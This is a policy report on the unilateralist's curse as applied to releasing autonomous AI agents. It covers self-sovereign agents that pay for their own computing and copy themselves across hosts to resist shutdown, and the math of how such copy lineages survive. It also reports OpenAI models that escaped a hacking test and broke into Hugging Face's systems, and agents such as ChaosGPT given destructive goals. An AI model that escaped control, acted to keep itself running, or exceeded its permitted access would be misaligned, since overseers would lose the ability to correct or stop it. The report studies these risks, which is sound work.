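# The unilateralist's curse and the release of autonomous AI agents

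## What it means to release an autonomous AI agent

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. People already use such agents to write programs, trade and take on freelance work. Normally somebody owns the agent, pays for the computers it runs on and can switch it off. But a person, company or state could, without asking anyone, set an agent running that has no owner. When any one member of a group can bring about an outcome for everybody, it tends to happen as soon as the least cautious member favours it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. How much the curse applies to AI agents depends on what "releasing" one means, since the word covers three acts that differ in who can perform them, what they cost and whether anyone can reverse them.

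### Models, weights and agent software

The models behind today's agents are neural networks. Training one produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, which are stored as files. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further on new material, which engineers call fine-tuning.

On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. Agent software gives the model a goal, then repeatedly prompts it for an action, carries out that action (opening a web page, running code, paying for an online service) and feeds back the result. The instructions can be very loose. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that users of recent systems such as OpenClaw need only state an aim like "make money" and the agent works out the steps.

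Developers let outsiders use a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum with many points between full secrecy and full openness, and one sharp break where the weights become public. A developer can tighten safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the whole system down before that point, but not after it.

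Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most developers of these models keep their training data and training code private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, count a release as open even if only the weights are published. That definition suits this report because running an agent requires the weights but not the training data.

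### Three acts that go by the name of release

Anyone who has a model's weights can publish them. At first, that means the organisation that trained the model, and few organisations can afford to train the most capable ones. Once a model is trained, publishing it takes little more than an upload, but Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune. They conclude that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

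Nobody can take back published model weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have removed its own download page to make the model harder to find, but existing copies on other people's machines would have kept working, and a corrected version would have helped only those who chose to install it.

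Users can also modify their copies of the model. They can easily remove filters that sit outside it, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo the safeguards inside any model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who downloads one of these models doesn't have to repeat the fine-tuning.

A developer who publishes weights has to find dangerous faults beforehand, and that has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but can never withdraw them once they are public. This permanence is also part of what users value,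 because a hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own premises need not fear that a supplier will withdraw it.

Publishing agent software requires programming but no training run or data centre, so a small team or a single person can do it. Copies of code spread as easily as copies of weights and are just as hard to recall. However, agent software does nothing without a model, and if it uses a hosted one, the company hosting that model can refuse its requests. No company can do this if the software runs on downloaded weights.

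Launching a running agent is the cheapest form of release. The launcher needs agent software, money for computing, and either an account with a model provider or downloaded weights. Qu and colleagues cite a report by the developer MiniMax that its M2.5 model costs about one dollar an hour to run under certain configurations. Heavier set-ups cost much more. Launching an agent is also usually the easiest to undo, since the owner can stop the program or cancel its passwords and accounts.

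A launcher can choose to give up the power to stop an agent, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, and not even its author can recall it once it is in place. Stopping one rogue contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed split of the entire network it ran on. Agents can now buy computing through such contracts and keep their cryptographic keys in a sealed area of a processor, where nobody, including the launcher, can read the keys or sign for the agent. Spore.fun, which started in 2024, runs agents this way. They hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, and they create successors.

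Such sealing stops the launcher from reading or steering the agent, but whoever owns the physical machine can still cut the power. To survive that, the agent needs somewhere else to run and a way to pay for it.

### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues, computer scientists in Singapore and at Berkeley, call an AI system a "self-sovereign agent" if it sustains its own operation without continuing human participation. Their definition has four parts. Operational independence means that the system carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time. Resource autonomy means that it obtains and uses enough money or computing power to keep itself going, with no fixed sponsor. Persistence means that it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, calls this "distributed presence". Adaptive capability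 means that the system changes its tools and strategies as conditions change.

An agent can have some of these features and lack others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels. The first is the familiar kind of agent, whose human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can end it at will. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and at least breaks even. They write this condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends over the same period on running the model, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. In their example, an agent earns $5 for online work such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 to run. However much money it has, an agent at this level still runs on one host or depends on one account, and closing that host or account ends it.

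An agent at the third level does not have this weak point, because it rents new machines, transfers its code, keys and memory to them, and continues running there. It survives as a series of copies, provided that new ones start running faster than hosts and authorities shut down old ones.

An agent that copies itself faster than its copies are shut down can still die out. Suppose each running copy starts new ones at a rate s and faces shutdown at a rate t, independently of the others. When s is greater than t, the textbook result is that a lineage starting with n copies dies out with probability (t/s)ⁿ. If copies arise twice as fast as they disappear, a lineage starting with one copy dies out half the time, while one starting with ten dies out about once in a thousand. Real shutdowns would not be independent, because a provider that learns to recognise one copy can ban the rest too, so the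 agent's true odds of survival are worse.

Whether a released agent can be shut down depends even more on where its model runs. If copies of the agent run on a dozen cloud providers but all call one company's hosted model, that company could cut them all off at once. Copies that carry open weights with them need only a sufficiently powerful computer, which could be anywhere, so one actor's decision to publish weights makes another actor's later launch harder to reverse.

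At the fourth level, the agent also revises its own strategies and code, testing each change before adopting it and reverting it if performance falls. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach" because the system can keep running regardless of what its developer later wants. How much control the developer gives up depends partly on the design. If all copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. Alternatively, each copy can keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. If the wallets are fully independent, the developer has neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the profitable arrangements to appear first.

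The paper exists in two versions, a month apart, which list different obstacles to self-supporting agents. In the March 2026 version, Qu and colleagues are fairly optimistic about money. They cite benchmarks on which agents earn enough to cover their running costs for a range of tasks, but add that these benchmarks mostly set one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-supporting agent would have to work continuously across many services in an open market. They also stress resistance from outside. Online platforms check identities, set puzzles to catch automated users and ban accounts. Fraudsters can hide instructions in the material an agent reads to trick it into handing over its funds.

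In the April version, Qu and colleagues shift the list of obstacles towards the agents' own weaknesses. They emphasise that agents do poorly on long freelance projects, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index benchmark. They also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together, that small early errors build up over a long run, and that an agent that rewrites its own instructions may break what used to work. The 2.5% figure dates from 2025 and is for models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Better models also tend to reduce unreliability over long tasks, although Qu and colleagues doubt that scale alone will remove it. Whether identity checks and bans remain obstacles depends instead on what platforms and governments choose to do.

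Hyperdimensional takes the bolder view that the best current systems may well have all four capabilities already, and that the only constraint inherent in the technology is the cost of computing, which every copy must somehow pay. The essay doesn't test the first claim. The second is sound but limited, and it explains why income matters so much.

Only partial examples have appeared in public so far. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and the agents of Spore.fun show that software can hold and spend money. According to Qu and colleagues, most such systems depend on one source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a single change in a platform's rules could put an end to them. Agents also do more ordinary work, on a tiny scale. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes commissioning an agent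 after a philosopher at Google DeepMind posted an email in which an agent, twelve days old by its own account, sought freelance work to pay for its computing.

### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can also slip out of human control without anyone releasing it. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing website. They were looking for solutions to the test, and no human had directed them to break in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hyperdimensional calls them rogue but not sovereign because they did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain computing power of their own. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased research model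 involved afterwards (OpenAI, 2026).

Preventing another accident like this is largely up to the company that ran the test, which can improve its containment and monitoring. No single organisation has that responsibility for deliberate launches, which some people already say they intend. Few organisations can train a strong model, but far more people can launch an agent, and their number grows whenever someone publishes the weights of a capable model. Any of them can launch one without the others' consent, and no one can veto it.

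## The unilateralist's curse: the model and its numbers

Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) developed the mathematics of the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They call any setting where one member can act for the whole group a unilateralist situation. They show that if each member follows their own judgment, the group takes harmful steps too often, even when every member wants only the common good. As a remedy, they propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should act alone less readily.

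### Deriving the result

Suppose that N actors, say companies, have each built a self-sovereign agent, and each wants to launch only if a launch would do the world more good than harm. The true value of a launch, V, is its total benefits minus its total harms. Nobody knows V, so each actor forms an estimate, which equals V plus an error d. Each error is as likely to be positive as negative, and the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's.

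An actor launches if the estimate V + d is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V. If V is −1, for example, an actor launches only after overestimating the value by more than 1. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. An actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and launches by mistake with probability

p = 1 − F(−V).

No launch happens only if all N actors hold back. Because their errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one actor launches is therefore

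P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

To calculate numbers from this formula, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Value is therefore measured in units of the typical error. A V of −1 means the launch's harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it, and a V of −3 means the harm is three times as large. The table gives P for launches of different values.

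| True value V | 1 actor | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | Actors needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 2 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 4 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 36.9% | 90.0% | over 99.9% | about 30 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 12.6% | 74.1% | about 510 |

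At V = −1, a single actor would launch about one time in six. With four actors, the chance that at least one launches is even, and with twenty a launch is close to certain, although each actor is as careful as before. A more harmful launch requires a bigger mistake, so someone is likely to make one only in a larger group. At V = −3, a launch occurs less than 3% of the time with twenty actors, but about three times in four with a thousand.

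The columns for five or twenty actors apply to publishing a frontier model's weights, and those for a hundred or a thousand apply to launching a running agent.

Adding actors always raises P, with one exception. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that P approaches 100% as N grows unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case nobody makes a big enough mistake, and P stays at zero however many actors there are. The bell curve has no maximum, so the figures for a thousand actors depend heavily on how often people make very large mistakes. If people make them more often than the bell curve implies, the figures in the bottom row of the table are too low.

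Group size also affects which launches have the greatest expected harm, which is P multiplied by the size of the harm. With five actors, expected harm peaks at 0.58 for launches with a value near −1, because worse launches seldom happen. With a thousand actors, it peaks at about 2.6 for launches with a value near −2.7. A large group is therefore exposed to very harmful launches that a small group would almost always avoid.

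Mistakes in the other direction rarely prevent a good launch. With V at +1, each actor wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but the launch is missed only if all five hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand times. The reverse is true when any one actor can block something good, because a single pessimist is then enough to stop it.

### Why good intentions and sound average judgment do not prevent it

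The actors in the model are unselfish, and their estimates are right on average. The group errs because it does whatever its most optimistic member favours. If errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the true value, the highest of twenty is 1.9 above it, and the highest of a thousand is 3.2 above it.

General optimism would add to the danger, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a separate fault because it could mislead even a lone actor. General pessimism could roughly cancel the curse in a group of moderate size, but as long as large overestimates remain possible, a growing group will eventually include someone who makes one.

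The spread of people's estimates matters as much as the harm a launch would do. If the standard deviation of the errors doubled to 2, a launch worth −1 would be as likely as one worth −0.5 in the table, and the chance that at least one of five actors launches would rise from 58% to 84%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the result and asks where it matters most. He expects views to differ widely on rare disasters, because there is little data and people must rely on theoretical models. He also singles out new technologies and areas with weak regulation, where no institution is ready to catch a mistake. He writes that future AI combines all three. Agents that run without an owner fit his description well, since nobody has a record of past launches that could be used to estimate the harm.

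The curse can arise even when a step is reversible, but irreversibility makes it worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing a mistaken step still wastes effort, and that some harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake. Actors who disagree may also keep reversing each other's work.

Many agent launches are of this milder kind. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that whoever operates an agent's model or servers can still shut it down, even if the agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet. The severe form of the curse applies to published weights and to agents that carry their own weights from one host to another.

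### How the curse differs from related problems

The unilateralist's curse most closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders estimate what an object is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much. The mathematics is the same, but the winning bidder mainly loses their own money, while the loss from an overoptimistic launch falls on everybody.

Experiments on the winner's curse indirectly support one of the model's premises, that actors simply follow their own estimates. In 1994, Holt and Sherman had people bid for an object when the seller knew more about its value than they did. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the bids with theoretical predictions. Buyers who fully allowed for what a successful bid implies about the object would have offered about 3.00, but the average bid was 3.78. In a version of the experiment where no such allowance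 was needed, the average bid was 2.03, almost exactly the predicted 2.00. The overbidding therefore came from neglecting what winning would reveal, rather than from a general tendency to bid high. The support is only indirect because the buyers were spending money in a laboratory and had nobody else's welfare to consider. The premise matters because, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses, the formal result holds only for actors who fail to correct for their situation.

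The unilateralist's curse can hold for the same people as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), although the two results seem opposed. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe theorems of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions because many heads are better than one. If five actors are considering a launch worth −1, any one of them alone would wrongly approve it 15.9% of the time, and a majority would do so 3.1% of the time. Under a rule that lets any one of them launch without the others, the same actors with the same errors would wrongly launch 57.8% of the time.

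Races and the tragedy of the commons also lead groups to do harmful things, but they involve private interests. In a race, an actor launches early because a rival might otherwise get there first, and may do so while wishing that everyone would slow down. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture and bears only a fraction of the damage, so together the herders ruin the pasture. That damage builds up over many decisions, whereas in the unilateralist's curse one actor's decision is enough to cause the harm.

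These problems differ in what would happen if everybody learned the true value of V. The curse would end immediately, because actors who care about the common good would all see that the launch is harmful. But the racers and the herders could know the harm and still carry on.

The remedies can still overlap. Armstrong sees pollution mainly as a coordination problem, but notes that governments negotiating over it have to exchange information and estimates of the benefits, which also counteracts the curse. A company might have several of these problems at once, for example if it overrates its agent's benefits and also fears a competitor.

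### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a case where one person's act clearly turned out badly. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported some from England to hunt and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants spread across the continent at about 100 kilometres a year. Australians have since built fences and introduced a rabbit virus to control them, but the animals still cost farmers an estimated $200 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*.

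Genetic evidence confirms that a single release was enough to start the invasion. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) analysed the DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Of the mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to one closely related group spread over thousands of kilometres. Genetic diversity also fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if the population had expanded from there.

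The same research shows that other settlers had released rabbits before Austin did. Rabbits were brought to mainland Australia more than 90 times before 1859, and records describe at least 30% of those importations as releases into the wild. Some of the animals established local populations, but none became invasive. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, while Austin's were partly wild, which probably made them better suited to the Australian countryside. The difference was partly luck. A granddaughter of Austin's brother recalled that the family could find only six wild rabbits, so they added seven from villagers' hutches.

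Austin's new rabbits differed from the old ones in a way that mattered, so the seventy years of harmless introductions that would have given him some reason for confidence were a poor guide. People who judge the next agent launch by the last few could make the same mistake, because the agents launched so far have depended on narrow sources of income and a more capable one might not.

The second example concerns information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each chose to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. They judged that the public benefit of explaining the mechanism outweighed the risk of helping more countries build the bomb, so they prepared an article explaining it.

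The American government went to court, and a judge blocked publication in March 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote the article, maintained that all the information came from unclassified sources, and other people soon found it too. Seven newspapers printed a letter in which physicists identified published sources that revealed the secret, and another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen who had disclosed it to a senator. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that November.

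Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication was a mistake, so the case is weak evidence that unilateral action does harm. It is better evidence that N can be underestimated. A count of the governments that held the secret would have put N at four, but far more people could work it out, and restraining one of them did not stop the others.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

The formula assumes that the group's members share a goal, that their errors are independent, that one member acting is enough to cause a launch, and that a launch has the same value whoever carries it out. Each assumption holds for only some releases of AI agents.

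**A shared goal.** Some people who launch agents will be trying to benefit the world, but Qu and colleagues expect others to seek profit or to treat the launch as an open-ended experiment. Bostrom and colleagues discuss self-interest in their 2013 notes. A self-interested actor can go wrong by overestimating the private gain, which resembles the winner's curse, or by pursuing a real gain at everyone else's expense. If V stands for the private value, the formula still gives the chance that somebody launches, but better information about the public harm might no longer stop a self-interested actor.

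The assumption of **independent errors** is doubtful in most groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" among voters, and prove a more modest jury theorem in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. One reason errors are correlated is that people often judge from the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is true of many expert panels and arguably of every courtroom. AI developers likewise read the same papers and test their models on the same benchmarks. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, everyone who relies on that test will underestimate the danger.

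Shared errors weaken the curse. In the extreme case, every actor makes the same error, so either all of them favour the launch or none does. The chance of a harmful launch at V = −1 is then 15.9%, however many actors there are. Real cases probably lie somewhere between identical and fully independent errors. The middle column below shows the results when each error has a common part and a private part of equal variance, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors.

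| Actors | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65.4% | 15.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84.3% | 15.9% |

If half of each actor's error is shared with the others, a hundred actors are about as dangerous as eleven whose errors are independent. This greatly reduces the risk, but the risk still grows with the size of the group and is far above that of a single actor. Nobody has measured how correlated the errors of potential launchers are. The correlation is probably higher among a few leading laboratories that exchange staff and methods than among thousands of scattered individuals.

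When the shared part of the error is large and positive, nearly everyone favours the harmful launch and few object. A vote or a second opinion then gives little protection, although either would work well against independent mistakes.

**One act is enough.** Armstrong gives an example where this condition does not hold. A researcher screening molecules by computer finds one that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Passing it to the next stage of development is safe even if the researcher is too optimistic, because many later stages are designed to catch dangerous drugs.

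An agent launch has no built-in sequence of later checks, but it can still fail. The agent may run out of money, or platforms may ban it before it has copied itself. Suppose only one launch in ten takes hold. At V = −1 with independent errors, the chance that any one actor causes lasting harm falls from 15.9% to 1.6%. The chance that at least one actor does so falls from 97% to 27% in a group of twenty, but is still 80% in a group of a hundred. An actor can also learn from a failed launch and try again, which gives the agent another chance to take hold.

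The assumption can also understate the danger, because it implies that a second launch adds nothing to the first. Among a hundred independent actors at V = −1, about sixteen would launch on average. Sixteen agents competing for money and computing power could do more harm than one, and authorities would have to find and stop them all. The assumption fits the publication of model weights better, because once one highly capable model is available to download, a second of similar ability usually changes less.

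The model assumes that an initiative has **the same value whoever acts**. But the value of an agent depends partly on who builds it, just as the effect of releasing rabbits in Australia depended on which rabbits they were. One builder might give an agent a harmless line of work, a spending limit and a wallet through which the builder can stop it. Another might tell an agent to make money by any means and give up all control of it. "Launching an agent" is therefore a different initiative for each actor, with a separate V.

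The model can cover a mix of beneficial and harmful agents. Suppose that twenty actors are each considering a launch, and that fifteen of the agents would be beneficial and five would be harmful, each with a value of −1. The chance of at least one harmful launch is the figure for five actors, 57.8%. The fifteen beneficial agents do not affect this chance. The relevant count is therefore the number of actors who might launch a harmful agent, which could be much smaller than the number able to launch any agent. General restraint would also prevent some beneficial launches along with the harmful ones.

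However, a builder's choices may not last. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that on Spore.fun, where agents create successors, the descendants came to behave differently from each other and agents exploited quirks of the platforms they used. A careful builder can predict the first version of such an agent much better than its later ones. If nobody can stop the agent, the estimate of V should include that uncertainty from the start, and good design only partly reduces it.

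Builders also cannot control some of the consequences. If an agent has no owner, the people it harms have nobody who can order a correction, however kind its original purpose. The assumption that the outcome doesn't depend on who acts is close to true for model weights, because a file has the same abilities whoever uploads it, and other people decide what to do with it afterwards.

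## Mistaken, differently motivated and reckless actors

Bostrom and colleagues defined the unilateralist's curse around actors who want what is best for the world but misjudge the harm, and they stress that self-interest does not cause it. A common summary, that the most optimistic or reckless actor decides for everyone, also covers two other kinds of actor. Some want something else, such as profit, a work of art or freedom for AI systems. Others are indifferent to the harm, or even intend it. All three kinds can end up launching the same agent, but information about the harm can stop someone who has misjudged it and gives someone who never cared about it no reason to stop.

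### Why one actor goes ahead

Bostrom and colleagues cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible case of well-meant misjudgment. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly guessed that other scientists were pursuing the same idea, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the American-led Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his speaking up did more harm than good, but he acted on his estimate of the consequences and changed course when he revised it.

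An actor who wants profit can release an agent without misjudging anything. In *Summoning @antihunterai*, Woo says his agent's core mission is to acquire capital, first to fund its own survival and then to buy as much computing power as possible. He expects money and computing power to decide who can compete in future, and urges anyone who agrees to sprint. That view is about private advantage, so it could be right even if such agents were bad for everyone else.

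Qu and colleagues argue that even a profit-seeking developer could give up some control of an agent, because an agent that depends on no single platform is harder to disrupt and may earn more over the long run.

People who want freedom for AI systems are harder to place. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), predicts that people will form emotional bonds with chatbots and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them. It also quotes the AI scientist Richard Sutton, who has said of AI succeeding humanity that "we should not resist succession". Holding such a view is not the same as planning a launch, but someone who acted on it might sincerely claim to serve the common good. In their 2013 notes, Bostrom and colleagues define the common good partly by the wellbeing of all persons and "other morally significant individuals", without saying who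 those are. If AI agents were included, the agents' freedom would count towards the value of a launch.

The mathematical model assumes that a launch has one true value, V, and that actors differ only in how accurately they estimate it. It therefore does not cover disagreement about whether an AI agent's interests count. Two people who disagree about this are estimating different quantities, and they could reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on every fact about the harm to humans.

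Some actors will go ahead regardless of what others decide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a project to alter the climate. Four agree to vote and accept the result, while the fifth wants to vote but is determined to go ahead whatever the outcome. The paper leaves open whether the fifth should have a vote at all. Conformity, as the paper defines it, could not restrain this nation in any case, because the principle applies only to those "acting out of concern for the common good".

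Some people want to cause harm on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. They killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. Very few of them ever attempt mass violence, so this figure is a poor guide to how many people would launch a harmful agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that people who want to cause such harm have done limited damage so far because they are somewhat rare and an individual generally lacks the means for a catastrophe. If anyone could build a dangerous AI system, only the rarity of such people would still limit the damage.

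### How the term came to cover AI agents

Writers applied the term "unilateralist's curse" to AI bots before capable agents existed. In 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan, a notoriously offensive message board, and let it post there. The forum post *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* described the episode as a case study in the curse.

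AutoGPT, a popular program released in 2023, let a user give a language model a broad goal, which the model then broke into steps and carried out. One of its first uses was ChaosGPT, an agent whose maker told it to "destroy humanity". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023) called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, arguing that once somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person has to ask for that harm.

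The newsletter's example resembles the unilateralist's curse in that one person is enough to cause the harm, and each additional person able to act makes it more likely. But it involves no misjudgment, because a person who asks an AI to cause severe harm, and gets it, has not overestimated the benefits to the world.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the problem later the same year in a passage on "unilateral actors", though they don't use the word "curse". They treat malice and recklessness as equally dangerous. Their example is a research team excited to publish an AI system with biological skills. The system might speed up research and save lives, but someone else could use it to make weapons. They write that the "least risk-averse research group" may decide the outcome in such a situation.

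An actor can be the least averse to risk without being the most optimistic. Suppose two teams agree that publishing a model has a 95% chance of doing some good and a 5% chance of doing great harm. One may still publish while the other refuses, because it is more willing to gamble, even though neither has misjudged the odds. They disagree about how much risk one group may impose on everybody else, and better estimates of the odds would not necessarily resolve that disagreement.

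The research team in the example may be entirely well-meaning, and the harm comes only if a hostile person later obtains the system. The value of publishing therefore depends on how many hostile people there are and what they can do, and a team that underestimates either will overestimate V.

Stretching the term in this way is useful because it draws attention to the number of people who can act, which matters whatever their motives. A regulator who wants to know whether a dangerous agent will appear needs to count everyone who could release one, including people who don't mean well.

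But the wider use of the term loses what was surprising about the original result, which was that it warned well-meaning people. A malicious person with a dangerous tool is an obvious threat, and a reader who learns about the curse from the example of ChaosGPT could easily conclude that well-meaning people have nothing to correct. The wider use can also be unfair to dissenters, because it puts a scientist who disagrees with colleagues about a risk in the same category as someone who wants a disaster. It also suggests that the remedies for the curse, such as sharing evidence or holding a vote, would work on people who have no interest in either.

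### Deliberate launches so far

Makers of AI agents and bots have stated a range of aims for launching them publicly, and most have named more than one. None of these launches is known to have caused a catastrophe.

Kilcher's model, GPT-4chan, had a research rationale. He trained it on 3.3 million discussion threads and ran nine copies for 24 hours. They wrote about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. In its defence, he pointed out that the model did better than similar ones on a test of truthfulness. Kilcher had uploaded the model to Hugging Face, whose head, Clément Delangue, said the company had thought it useful to see what a model trained on such data could do and to draw attention to its risks. The forum post about the episode questioned Kilcher's defence and suggested that the high score might reflect a weakness in the test. Such a weakness would also be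 worth knowing about, but finding it didn't require running the bots on the board.

This case is fairly close to the curse as defined, since the dispute was about whether the benefits outweighed the harm. It is less clear whether others had considered the same step and held back. The forum post's author was surprised that apparently nobody had done it sooner, but that could be due to either restraint or lack of interest. The bots were much simpler than today's agents and ran for only a day. The weights have lasted longer, because people downloaded and copied them before Hugging Face disabled downloads.

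ChaosGPT's instructions were far more alarming than anything it did. Its maker told it to destroy humanity, "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". It ran some web searches, picked out the Tsar Bomba, an enormous Soviet nuclear weapon, and posted about it on Twitter. Hendrycks and colleagues say it failed because it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. The goal given to an agent is weak evidence of what its maker wants, because someone might write such instructions as a joke or to make a point about safety. If so, the maker was relying on the agent to fail, which would be much more dangerous with a more capable model.

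Other makers want to create something like life. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, a 2024 paper, describes a program that evolves on a blockchain. Its stated goal is to create artificial agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". The researchers ran the program on a test network in 2022 and planned to move it to the main one. They work in artificial life, a field that has long tried to produce evolution that never stops generating new forms.

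Spore.fun applied this idea to language-model agents. Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed it as an experiment in AI evolution and, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), a "hunger games for AI agents". Agents whose cryptocurrencies reach a set market value can produce successors, and those that do badly die out. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that selection depends on markets and online attention, whereas earlier experiments used a fixed test inside a closed simulation. Exposure to the real world is therefore part of the purpose, so an experimenter with this aim could not move to a sealed laboratory, even after agreeing that it would be safer. A biologist would call unplanned behaviour in later generations a success, though a platform's security team might disagree.

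Automaton is the launch that best fits the original idea of the curse. CryptoRank's *Buterin slams Web4 superintelligent AI* reports that its maker, Sigil Wen, announced it on X on 17 February 2026, calling it the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself with no human involved. The project page for Conway Research's *Automaton* advertises agents that need no human operator and that stop existing if they cannot pay their way. It also sets out three laws for the agents, the highest of which forbids harming people and takes priority over an agent's survival. Another allows an agent to earn its living only by honest work.

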